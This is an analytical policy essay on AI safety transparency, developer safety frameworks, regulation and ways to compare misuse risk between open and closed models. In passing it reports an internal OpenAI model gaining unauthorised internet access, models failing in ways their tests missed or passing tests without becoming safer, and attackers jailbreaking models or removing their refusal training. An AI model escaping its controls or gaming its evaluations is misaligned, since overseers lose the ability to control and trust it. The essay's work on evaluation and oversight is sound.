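The developer of a closed model usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards, but the developer chooses most of the tests and decides what to publish. Only four of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index had tested their flagship models for risks before release and reported the results at release: AI21 Labs, IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of these, only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None of the 13 disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its capability tests, so a reader cannot tell how much of a good score came from memorized answers.

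System cards can also come late. According to Stanford HAI, Google took so long to publish one for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

Government institutes can often see more than the public, including models with their safeguards off, but their independence is not guaranteed. CAISI, which had been renamed CAISSI, is part of the US Commerce Department, and its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Outsiders also could not read the rules of the government's voluntary arrangement with developers. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from across the political spectrum had asked the White House to publish its framework for AI security.

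Private reviewers depend even more on the developer. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside evaluators publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, since a competitor could learn a lot from a detailed report. But the same control would let a developer remove findings that hurt its reputation, and readers may be unable to tell why something was cut.

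In September 2026 Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. A letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton welcomed this only on certain conditions, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Embedded evaluators could see records that no API shows, but Goyal and colleagues note that a few people with deep access may be less independent than many people with little access. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long campaigned on the dangers of AI.

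Evaluators also have secrets to protect, especially their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements are particularly bad at protecting evaluators' privacy. An open model avoids this problem because evaluators can run it on their own machines without showing the developer anything.

### Models that outsiders have never seen

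These checks usually start when a developer is about to release a model, but its staff may have used the model for months by then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares testing before release to crash tests for cars, which work because the main danger is to the customer, but an AI model can do harm while only its developer has it. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have covered it.

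Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. *Beware delaying public deployment* dates the start of internal use to 24 February 2026 and notes that the general public still could not use this first version four months later.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The announcement showed the public how good the model was at mathematics, but not how it behaved. Two months later, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that during limited internal use the model had failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI had paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before it let some staff use the model again. The company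 handled the problem sensibly by its own account, but outsiders could not have discovered the problem or checked the repair. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before giving many employees access to a model.

Releasing a model earlier would shorten the period in which only the developer can see its faults, but if the model is very good at hacking, it would also give defenders less time to prepare. Giving a few outsiders access before release mostly avoids this trade-off. Open weights do not help outsiders check a model before release, because the weights become available only then.

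### Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, doubts that outsiders can yet audit the most important safety claims (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). An auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted way to test it, and she thinks neither exists for the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and when a model does well on a test of its behaviour, it is hard to know whether training has made it safer or only taught it to pass the test.

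She concludes that producing evidence is more urgent than verifying claims. Investigators should work like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for many ways to test them. They should also publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could judge the conclusions for themselves.

Cotra expects three benefits. Developers could copy one another's safety methods, which is hard now because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. The public could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one and present the result as independent.

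Cotra's argument is strongest for loss of control and weaker for other risks. Testers already have workable methods for measuring how often jailbreaks succeed or how well a model can hack, and an auditor can use them to check a developer's figures. She also admits that publication has limits in practice. Her own team described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts or code, so another team could criticise the investigation but not repeat it exactly.

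### Tang's tests that anyone could replay

Even if the developer of a closed model publishes all its test results, outsiders cannot confirm that the results came from the model customers use, or that the record of the tests is complete. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026), Taiwan's first digital minister, points out that a developer can change a closed model without changing its name.

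Tang proposes three steps to fix this. First, the developer publishes a hash of each version it offers. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight would almost certainly produce a different code. Second, the developer runs the tests for its system card inside secure hardware that records every question and answer and certifies that nobody has altered the record. Third, it deposits an identical copy of the model, which becomes public under conditions set in advance, for example once public models are ahead of it on every risk the developer tracks. Once the copy is public, anyone could compute its hash, repeat the tests and compare the answers. Before then, a mathematical proof could show, without revealing the weights, that the deposited model had produced particular answers.

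This would address the cheating that Goyal and colleagues found hard to detect from outside, in which a developer passes off one answer as another. It might also have helped UK AISI, which could not verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. To do so, however, the hash would have to cover the filters as well as the weights, and developers change filters often.

The proposal has gaps. Even a perfect record of badly chosen tests is poor evidence, and a model used only by the developer's staff would have no public hash. In the last step, a closed developer would eventually have to publish its weights, which many would refuse to do for commercial reasons. If a developer waited until open models had surpassed its model on every risk, the model could be long off the market before anyone could prove a claim about it false. Most of the proposal is already possible for open models, because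 anyone can download a model file, compute its hash and rerun a published test on it.

### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

Some evidence would help an attacker. A full record of a model giving good advice on a biological weapon is the best proof that the model is dangerous, but it also contains the advice. A universal jailbreak would also help an attacker for as long as it works. This is less of a problem for much of the evidence Cotra wants, because a record of how often a model cheats in tests would be of little use to a criminal.

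Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* accepts that companies must withhold some material, but proposes that they publish their redaction rules and redact only very dangerous information and key trade secrets with little bearing on risk. A company should also mark any redaction that hides something important for judging the danger. Outside experts with no stake in the company would read the unredacted version and state publicly whether the redactions were reasonable and whether key evidence was missing.

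Readers would then know that something was missing and that someone independent had seen it. A public report could still give the failure rate, the number of attempts and the testers' skill without printing any dangerous answers. But the arrangement works only if the company cannot choose sympathetic experts or edit their comments, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been seeking that kind of control over outside evaluators' reports.

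## Do safety commitments survive competition and politics?

Developers write most of the safety rules for their own models. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the company uses or releases it. Following a framework is easy while every model stays well below the limits it sets. In the second half of 2026, some models came close to those limits, and caution began to take up developers' time and computing power. Their actions then are better evidence than their earlier promises, provided that the promises were specific enough to break and outsiders can tell whether the developers kept them.

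### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It planned to test the model and strengthen its safety and security controls during that time. Axios reported that only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime, in controlled environments. Z.ai also started a programme that lets open-source maintainers have a GLM model scan their code for bugs.

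The company set a two-week period before publication but apparently no test result that the model had to reach. There also seems to be no public account of what the company tested or changed during that time.

GLM-5.3's weights were out by 24 September, when *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed it among the most capable open models. Even if the delay strengthened the safeguards, they were still weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them at least 64% of the time with simple techniques, and the model refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. Only Z.ai and its partners had used the earlier version, so outsiders can't measure the effect of the two-week delay.

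The delay may have helped defenders more than it improved the model's safeguards. Partners with early access could look for flaws in their own software before anyone could download GLM-5.3, but many organisations could not install patches that quickly.

Z.ai's two-week delay was probably long enough for a quick outside test. The British and American institutes had examined Kimi K3's hacking ability before Moonshot published its weights, which was only 11 days after announcing the model. Z.ai could have used a similar test to decide whether to publish. It acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication, so the delay was its last chance to act on a bad result.

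### How DeepSeek decides whether to publish weights

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 is more ambitious, because it applies to every future model and sets out a procedure. The company first decides how it wants to release a model. The policy requires separate assessments for offering the model through a website or API and for publishing its weights.

Staff then test the model for loss of control, harmful manipulation, help with cyberattacks, and chemical or biological dangers. In each of these four areas, 程 reports, they ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release reduce the risk enough. If a model is meant for download, they test it without the external filters.

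Next they assign the model a level in each risk area by comparing it with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones.

| Level | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open model, but weaker than the leading closed ones | An analysis of how close the model comes to the company's red lines; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after publication; consideration of a release in stages; approval by an ethics committee |
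| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | The same analysis, which must find a safety margin that the company documents internally; approval by the committee |

Suppose DeepSeek's next model is as good at hacking as the best open model but worse than the best closed ones, and weaker in biology than other open models. It would be at L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for biology, and the L2 rating alone would be enough to send the weights to the committee.

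For each possible harm, staff also record how severe and how likely it is, how uncertain they are and why, how much the release adds to the risk, and how much risk has accumulated. The running total partly addresses the problem of many small additions compounding. If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead. It can then suspend the release, use a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 魏 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线*.

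Because the levels depend on what other companies have released, a model that would be at L3 today could be at L1 in a year without becoming any less dangerous. The red lines do not depend on competitors, but a model at L1 needs no red-line analysis. Open models also trail closed ones by several months, so they will rarely reach L3, and the strictest rule will rarely apply to them.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, who come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Some of the people who approve a release therefore probably do work that depends on it. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary.

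The policy also relies on licences and terms of use to forbid the harms it covers. But *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, and the standard MIT licence does not restrict how people use the software. Unless the company adds other terms, this protection has little effect.

It is too early to judge whether DeepSeek will keep its commitment. 刘 notes that companies' own safety rules may not survive a conflict with commercial interests. The first evidence will be the model card, a document that accompanies each release. DeepSeek has promised that the card will name the risk areas assessed, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give reasons for the release. Readers can check that the card includes these items, and anyone with enough hardware can rerun published tests on the weights. But they will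 have to rely on DeepSeek's own account of the safety margin of an L3 model.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow down if a model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model in development. It said it would expand testing and slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

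OpenAI gave details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it checked its safeguards in smaller ones. Many other tasks involving Astra or hacking had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems.

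OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. The monitoring keeps using this computing power after a pause ends, while a competitor that monitors less can use the same amount to improve its models.

The stronger protections soon failed. On 20 September, an internal research model gained limited internet access without permission, according to 字母AI's *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026). OpenAI paused training and testing of its most advanced models, and eight days later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

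OpenAI therefore acted on its commitment in August and stopped again when the first pause was not enough. The cancelled release is stronger evidence than the announcements, because customers could see that the product did not appear. A company can cancel a disappointing product and cite safety as the reason, but a second unauthorised escape onto the internet makes OpenAI's explanation plausible. OpenAI lost little by cancelling, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

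Outsiders can check much less of what happened in training. They cannot see which runs stopped, and OpenAI did not publish the result that would allow its largest run to start. Cotra notes that Anthropic also reported slowing reinforcement learning for safety, but doubts that outsiders can yet audit companies' claims about losing control of AI.

OpenAI also planned to rewrite the framework that had just slowed it down, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company wanted its rules to cover training and testing as well as release, which was reasonable because the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was one it never planned to release. But OpenAI could also use its power to rewrite the rules to weaken them when they start to matter.

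### Anthropic's withdrawn promise and its later delay

In February 2026, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios quotes the company's reasoning that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards.

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training anyway. On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model would start in January at the earliest instead of November. The company wanted at least six more weeks to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developer intends. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining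 to January*). 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and would wait longer if it had not met its standards by January.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is a less direct test than OpenAI's pauses, which followed evidence of a specific danger. The delay also left every Claude model on sale. But if it postpones the next model's release by six weeks and open developers keep their present pace, Anthropic will lose between a fifth and a third of the four-to-seven-month lead that closed models have at hacking.

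Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it trains any model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The aim is to prevent a cycle in which each model improves the next faster than people can study them.

Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports his view that even 14 days would stop a new model from working on its successor as soon as its own training ends. Anthropic will wait two weeks on its own but would accept two or three months if its competitors had to wait too, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much competition matters.

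InfoQ also quotes a commenter who suspects both companies of using fear to gain federal protection from Google, open models and China. Both may well benefit from new rules, but that doesn't explain why they would accept delays before any rules exist. A better objection is that a company near the front can accept a six-week delay more easily than one that is behind, so we can't assume that Anthropic would accept one if it were losing customers to a stronger model.

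| Commitment | What it specified | Kept by early December 2026? | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai: delay GLM-5.3's weights | Two weeks, but no required result | Apparently | The published model, but not what changed during the delay |
| DeepSeek: separate approval for publishing weights | The steps, but not the exact limits | Too early to tell | Future model cards and weights, but not the internal safety margin |
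| OpenAI: slow down near the Critical level | The trigger, but not the result that ends the slowdown | Yes, by its own account | Release dates, but not training runs |
| Anthropic: pause if a model outgrows control | A condition that is hard to measure | Withdrawn in February | The change in the policy's text |
| Anthropic: delay pretraining | January at the earliest, but no published standard for starting | So far | Very little from outside the company |
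| Anthropic: wait before using a new model to improve others | 14 days, for models that "advance the frontier" | Too early to tell | Very little from outside the company |

The open developers' commitments are easier to check in one respect, because the public eventually gets the model. But Z.ai had only one chance to get its delay right, while OpenAI could pause again in September.

### Rules that weaken when a competitor goes first

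Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its promise appears in other frameworks as a formal clause. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

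Competitors' open models can loosen other duties as well. An August 2025 framework collected by METR (2025) requires measures against the theft of unreleased weights, such as encryption and limits on staff access, but the requirement lapses if a stronger open model is already on the market. Under DeepSeek's policy, a competitor's stronger open model can similarly move DeepSeek's own model from L2 to L1.

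Each of these rules is reasonable by itself. A thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than one he can download, and withholding a model achieves little if everyone already has a better one. The strongest argument for such clauses is that a developer may lose customers to a less careful company if it is the only one to keep strict rules, which would leave the public worse protected.

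When many developers set their safeguards by comparison with models already released, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them, including companies that disapproved of it. If a company published a model with dangerous hacking skills after hardly any testing, DeepSeek could then treat a slightly weaker model as L1, a closed developer could guard the weights of its own weaker models less carefully, and another could argue that it needs fewer safeguards.

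Open releases make this worse because a dangerous model stays available once it is published, so other developers' weaker rules can become permanent. If a government orders a dangerous closed model offline, those developers no longer have a reason to keep the weaker rules.

Developers could keep the sensible part of these clauses by letting an independent body decide whether a competitor's release has changed the risk. They would also need limits that stay the same whatever others publish, at least for the worst harms. OpenAI's Critical level worked as such a limit in August. It depended on Astra's own ability, and the company slowed down even though its competitors had not promised to do the same.

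### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic technical information, is exempt from the first two requirements but must still meet the other two.

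This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, protect them against attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

The limit makes sense because a small open model for translating recipes doesn't need the same paperwork as one that can build exploits. But computing power is an imperfect guide to danger. Z.ai more than doubled its model's exploitation scores in about two months of further training, which takes far less computing power than training a new model from scratch. Developers of open models will also struggle to report incidents that happen on other people's computers.

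California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and has no exemption for open weights. Developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

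These limits start only when a company learns of an incident, so they would not have shortened the seven months Anthropic took to notice its January incident. The laws also cover only serious incidents. California's definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the false tip to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly not count.

SB 53 may have more influence on safety frameworks because it requires large developers to publish one and follow it. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company can still weaken its rules, but it has to do so openly, and it risks a fine if it doesn't follow them.

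### Washington's mixed signals

The federal government had no comparable law by early December 2026. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the government's voluntary review of advanced models exempts open models from American companies. The review's rules are unpublished, so outsiders cannot check how wide the exemption is or why it exists.

If the report is correct, the exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. The government can ask a closed developer to fix or withdraw a model after release, as it did with Fable 5, but a review of an open model is useful mainly before its weights are released. The exemption may have a political reason, since officials want American alternatives to Chinese open models and a review could delay those alternatives. Its practical effect is uncertain because even closed developers can decline to take part.

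On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees warned in a report that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, useful and easy to adapt. The chairs called this a security risk and argued that the models would take years to remove later. They wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models instead.

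These proposals address dependence on China more than misuse. Even if government contractors have to replace Chinese models with American ones, criminals can still download either. The ban could protect a power station from hidden flaws in a Chinese model, but an American open model would need the same testing before anyone could call it safer.

Three major proposals in Congress would regulate advanced models more directly. All of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and all would leave stronger state laws in force. They differ in how much they would demand of developers:

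- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

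Approval before release would matter most for open models, while evaluators inside a company could do more about the dangers of closed models that only staff use. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would be relatively easy to apply to a closed model. But if someone altered an open model before it caused harm, a court would have to decide how much the original developer was at fault.

None of the three was law by 4 December, but Lotz expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and saw growing pressure for restrictions. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. That would protect laws such as California's, though developers might face different rules in different states.

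### A safe harbour for open models, or the same tests for all?

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a legal safe harbour that would encourage leading American developers to publish weights. A safe harbour protects companies from liability or penalties if they meet certain conditions.

These developers want permission to cooperate against security threats, including model theft and unauthorised distillation, without breaking antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Under the proposal, a company that accepted this protection would have to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation.

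A release schedule would help customers, who cannot plan around occasional American releases and so often choose Chinese models. Several companies could host the same American model, and competition between them would push prices down towards the cost of computing. The public would get these benefits in return for letting powerful companies cooperate.

The schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators. Suppose a company must publish a model in June to keep its legal protection, and in May a tester finds that altered copies might help a novice make a biological weapon. The company would have a strong reason to dispute the finding. The law would have to let the company miss the date or publish a less dangerous model without losing its protection, and someone else would have to choose the tester.

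Hedlin proposes instead that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers of open models, and pay them only when their models meet set standards for performance and safety. He also wants government agencies to prefer secure open models where they need to adapt a model or run it themselves. His plan would reward safety directly if the standards cover altered copies and do not weaken when a competitor publishes something dangerous.

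He thinks open models will probably need separate safety rules because users can change them and developers cannot recall them. That is compatible with Amodei's demand for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models if the law sets the same limit on harm for everyone but lets testers use different methods for open and closed models. Testers would attack a closed model's service and check how well its weights are protected. For an open model, they would remove the safeguards and test the modified model.

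Small developers may fear that compulsory tests would cost too much and protect the largest companies from competition. Testing only models whose dangerous abilities exceed a threshold would address much of this concern, since most open models would fall below it. Public money could pay for tests of models near the threshold. Exempting a highly capable model because its developer is small or its weights are public would be much riskier.

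A safe harbour can therefore work alongside equal tests if it rewards developers for publishing models that pass and still requires them to take the tests. An exemption for open models, such as the one in the White House review, would remove the check where a mistake is hardest to correct.

Foreign developers are a harder problem for equal testing. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall reports that Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist, doubts that restrictions on American companies would keep capable models from attackers elsewhere. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were open Chinese models. If American law delays only American releases, customers may switch to models that no American regulator has approved.

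Congress could reduce this problem by applying the same tests to any company that offers a highly capable model to American customers, including cloud companies that host Chinese models. A host selling access to a new Kimi model would then need evidence about its safety, even if Moonshot had published the weights abroad. This would protect ordinary customers and give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate with testers. But it would not stop attackers who download the weights and run them on their own machines. Only an agreement with China or restraint by developers could keep a dangerous model from them.

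## What evidence would settle the comparison?

Giving every developer the same tests would help settle the argument only if the tests compared open and closed models fairly. Many published comparisons are unfair because they set a strong closed model, with its filters running, against a weaker open one in its original state. Nobody can tell whether a difference in the results comes from the models' abilities, their training or the publication of the weights.

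### Which models to compare, and in what state

A fair test would start with two models that are equally good at something dangerous when neither has safeguards. Testers would have to match them separately for each kind of harm, because two models that are equally good at hacking may differ widely in biology. Open models trail closed ones by 3 to 12 months depending on the ability, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026).

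At least two suitable pairs of models exist. For hacking, testers could compare Claude Fable 5, as customers get it, with an altered copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which in AISI's tests roughly matched a version of Fable 5 without cyber safeguards. For biology, they could use an older pair, OpenAI's open gpt-oss and one of the company's leading closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below the closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge.

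Testers would then attack each model as criminals would use it. They would leave the closed model's filters, monitoring and account bans in place, but remove the open model's refusal training before the test began. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index that partly meets this standard. The company tests closed models through the developer's service and runs open ones itself without safety filters. It also sends harmless requests, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. But the open models apparently keep their refusal training, which an attacker could remove.

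The result also depends on who attacks. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks, skilled developers with one powerful machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to an AI developer's. A closed service can keep some of these people out, while a published model is available to all of them at once. Testers should report a separate result for each group. For an open model, the result for ordinary users should include anything a professional team could have prepared, because those users can download it.

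Each attacker should also get several attempts, because testers can't reliably calculate from a single attempt how much persistence helps. In December 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, gave 15 open models 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations, with five attempts at each. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of attempts, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). If each attempt had independently had a 44.2% chance of success, the model would have complied at least once with about 95% of the requests. The actual figure was 68.3%, which suggests that it refused some requests almost every time.

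### Testing before and after safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) proposes that developers test every model twice. An ability test on a version that refuses nothing would estimate how much harm the model could help with, and a safeguard test on the public version would measure how often it does help.

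Tests of a model's refusals and tests of its dangerous abilities can each mislead without the other. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be very dangerous if somebody gets past the refusals, and a model that answers everything may know nothing useful to a criminal. If a model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, Bowen and colleagues think its developer may be able to offer it through an API but should not publish the weights. If it lacks those abilities, publishing the weights may be safe, although weak refusals would be a warning about the developer's next, more capable model.

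The team tried this on four closed models of the time. It had no versions of them without safeguards, so it estimated the models' abilities with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions harmless enough for them to answer. It then rewrote the questions as requests that somebody trying to make a chemical weapon might send, and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe.

| Model | Correct answers in chemistry | Dangerous requests answered | Conclusion with limits of 60% and 20% |
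|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | May be safe through an API, but not with open weights |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | May be safe even with open weights |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | May be safe even with open weights |

As Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) make clear in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, the limits are arbitrary. If the limit for chemistry were 80%, all four models would pass the ability test, and the team would have no objection to releasing any of them. Somebody therefore has to set the limits before seeing the results. The sample was also only 39 requests. At that size, a measured rate of 15% is compatible with a true rate of about 30%, so the true rates of even the three better models might exceed the 20% limit.

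The ability test matters most for an open model, because attackers can modify the public version to refuse nothing. Open Llama 3 models kept their chemistry scores after the team trained them to stop refusing. An attacker can also train new skills into a published model, so Tse and colleagues would judge it by what a well-resourced group could get out of it. They add that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. This lower limit makes sense if testers have examined only the released version. If they have already made the model as dangerous as they can, the lower limit would partly count the same risk twice.

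### Five measures and the data for them

Both tests show how a model behaves on one day. To compare open and closed models over months of real use, researchers would need at least five measures, and most of these have much better data for closed models.

| Measure | Data for closed models | Data for open models |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to break the safeguards | Prices for four leading models, and expert hours for some others | Many jailbreak tests, but very few tests of altered copies |
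| Time to notice and fix a fault | A few detailed cases, mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic | Hardly any |
| Share of copies that get the fix | Nearly all on a hosted service, because the developer controls it | None |
| How much outsiders can verify | Scores for what companies disclose, but no count of claims that outsiders have repeated | The same, although outsiders can repeat more of the tests |
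| Benefit to defenders | Flaws found by selected partners | Flaws found by Z.ai's models, perhaps counted differently |

The gap that researchers could fill soonest is how much effort an attack takes. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile training before release. Wallace and colleagues ran those tests. Researchers also measure effort in different units, including training steps, tokens and computing power. Step counts can make an attack look harder than it is, because even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Money and skilled working time would be better units, because testers could use them for both open and closed models.

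The share of copies that have been fixed is much harder to measure. People were downloading gpt-oss more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, but a download count can't show how many copies are still in use or which version they are. Researchers can compare the weights of published models to work out which ones descend from which, and could use this to estimate how many public variants include a fix, but the estimate would not cover private copies.

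For defenders, the useful figure is the number of flaws they repair before attackers exploit them, because finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody fixes it. To measure the benefit of openness, researchers would also have to find out whether the same defenders could have used a closed model instead.

### An example with invented numbers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a closed model and an open model are equally good at hacking. Each year, attackers find eight jailbreaks of the closed model that would rate as serious on a scale such as Anthropic's. Each jailbreak works for 13 days before the developer blocks it, so attackers can misuse the model on 104 days a year if those periods don't overlap.

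Attackers can misuse the open model every day, but its release adds exposure only until somebody else would have published an equally capable model. Suppose that would have taken 90 days in one case and 10 in another. Counting only days of exposure, the open model does better than the closed one in both cases. But if attackers find only two jailbreaks of the closed model a year, its exposure falls to 26 days, which is better than the open model's in the 90-day case and worse in the 10-day case.

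A day with a working jailbreak for a closed model is usually less dangerous than a day with an open model, because fewer people can take advantage of it. Say ten attackers a day would use the open model. On a day when a jailbreak works, only three of them get hold of the jailbreak, and monitoring stops one, which leaves two. Damage per attack can also differ. Suppose an attack through the closed service does three times as much damage, because the service runs the model faster than any hardware the attackers can afford.

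| Invented case | Exposed days | Days × attackers per day | Days × attackers × damage per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, eight jailbreaks a year | 104 | 208 | 624 |
| Closed, two jailbreaks a year | 26 | 52 | 156 |
| Open, substitute after 90 days | 90 | 900 | 900 |
| Open, substitute after 10 days | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Once we count attackers, the closed model with eight jailbreaks does better than the 90-day open release, and the one with two does better than both open releases. When we also count the damage per attack, the 10-day open release does best again. Modest changes in numbers that nobody has measured well can reverse the ranking.

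The example also favours the open model because it stops counting that model's exposure when a substitute appears, but counts the closed model's jailbreaks for the whole year. Once an equally capable model can be downloaded, a new jailbreak of the closed model adds little danger either. If the eight jailbreaks are spread evenly over the year, only about 26 of the 104 days of exposure fall within the first 90 days, and about three within the first 10. If counting stops on the same date for both models, the closed model has fewer days of exposure in both cases. Counting its whole year is fair only if the developer keeps improving it so that no downloadable model catches up.

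### Replacing the guesses with measurements

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate some of these numbers. In the paper's model, the expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the damage from a successful one, times the average chance of success. The developer calculates this with and without the AI model and takes the difference.

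Safeguards reduce an attacker's chance of success by using up their time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a beginner needs 100 answers and could get them in 10 days from a model that refuses nothing. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the beginner needs 40 days to reach the same chance of success, and may give up before then. Testers measure the extra time by paying skilled people to get past the safeguards, adding a time penalty whenever the developer would have banned them. For an open model, the extra time would be close to zero once someone had published a copy without refusals.

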